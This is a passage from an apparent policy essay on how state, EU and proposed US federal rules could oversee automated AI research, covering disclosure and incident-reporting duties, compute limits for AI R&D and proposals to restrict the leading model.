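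The laws may still apply to automated research indirectly, because they penalise a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI R&D in their frameworks, so ignoring one could lead to a fine. But a company can change or remove a threshold as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The laws also ban materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Estimates of AI progress are so uncertain that a company could defend quite a wide range of figures as reasonable.

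New York has the simplest way to fill the gap. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the final law gives rulemaking powers to a new office in the state's financial regulator. The bill's text lets that office consider additional reporting requirements for safety and transparency, so it could plausibly ask for some of Chan and colleagues' metrics without a new law. Large developers each pay a proportional share of the office's costs.

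Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter lists the ability to automate AI R&D among the capabilities that developers should consider when they look for severe risks. It also sets deadlines of between two and 15 days for first reports of serious incidents, depending on the harm. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), disclosures under the Act go directly to regulators, whereas California requires public ones. The Act's main duties apply to models that companies put on the European market, so it is less clear how far they cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

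### Compelling companies to disclose more

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) would go much further than the state laws. Developers would send the US government confidential quarterly reports on automated AI R&D, including auditable metrics and an account of human oversight. They would also report any material change within four business days. Private verifiers might help later, but the group wants the government alone to impose binding consequences.

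Four days is a realistic deadline for reporting a decision, such as letting agents start large training runs without approval. It is far too short to detect a change in the pace of progress, which METR took eleven weeks to estimate even roughly. A workable rule would therefore need to list reportable events, and the permissions a company gives its agents would be a good first item.

Legislators currently get much less information. From 2027, California's legislators will receive a yearly report of anonymised, combined information on safety incidents, though state officials may choose to forward individual reports. Requiring companies to tell legislators more would help legislators write better laws, but it would also expose trade secrets and security weaknesses to more people. Regular confidential briefings with a few standard figures would carry less risk than handing over internal documents.

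Congress has also considered a national system. The draft Great American AI Act would require large developers to be more open. In exchange, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, it would stop states from enforcing laws specifically about AI development for three years. That could suspend duties such as the Illinois audits before anyone learned how well they worked. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Republican congressman Chip Roy called overriding state laws a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

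A later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create a public register of large developers and require incident reports within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the bill would also cover companies with little revenue but very high spending on AI development. This matters for automated research because a company could put all its effort into improving its own models and sell almost nothing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly favours rules that apply to a company once its yearly spending on AI R&D or compute passes a threshold, whatever models it releases.

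### Limiting the compute used for research

Governments could also limit how much compute a company uses for AI R&D, which would be one way to carry out IFP's plan to move chips from automated research to other work. How well this would work depends on whether researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't settle.

Suppose a government halves a company's research compute, and labour and compute were equally important beforehand. If labour can replace compute as easily as Whitfill and Wu's basic model suggests, research output falls by about 27%, and the company can recover the lost output by making its researchers 1.6 times as productive. If labour can't replace compute at all, as their alternative model suggests, output halves and extra labour doesn't help. AI agents would provide much of the extra labour, and they need chips too, so a limit that also covered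 the compute used to run agents would be harder to get around.

A company could also relabel its research as product work. The same chips can switch between serving customers and running experiments, and testing a product can look like testing a research idea. To help inspectors tell the difference, IFP wants the US to build a data centre whose use outsiders can fully verify, and to fund research and prizes for better verification tools.

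The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quoted in June 2026, suggested restricting a model instead of chips. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. Howard argued that the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, and that no company could use its lead to gain too much power. But another company could advance the frontier by using the model to overtake the leader. The leader could also avoid the restriction by keeping its best model secret. Howard himself opposes slowing down and would rather make self-improving AI as widely available as possible.

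Neither limit would bind companies in countries that hadn't adopted it. For those companies, IFP proposes that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without the owner's cooperation.
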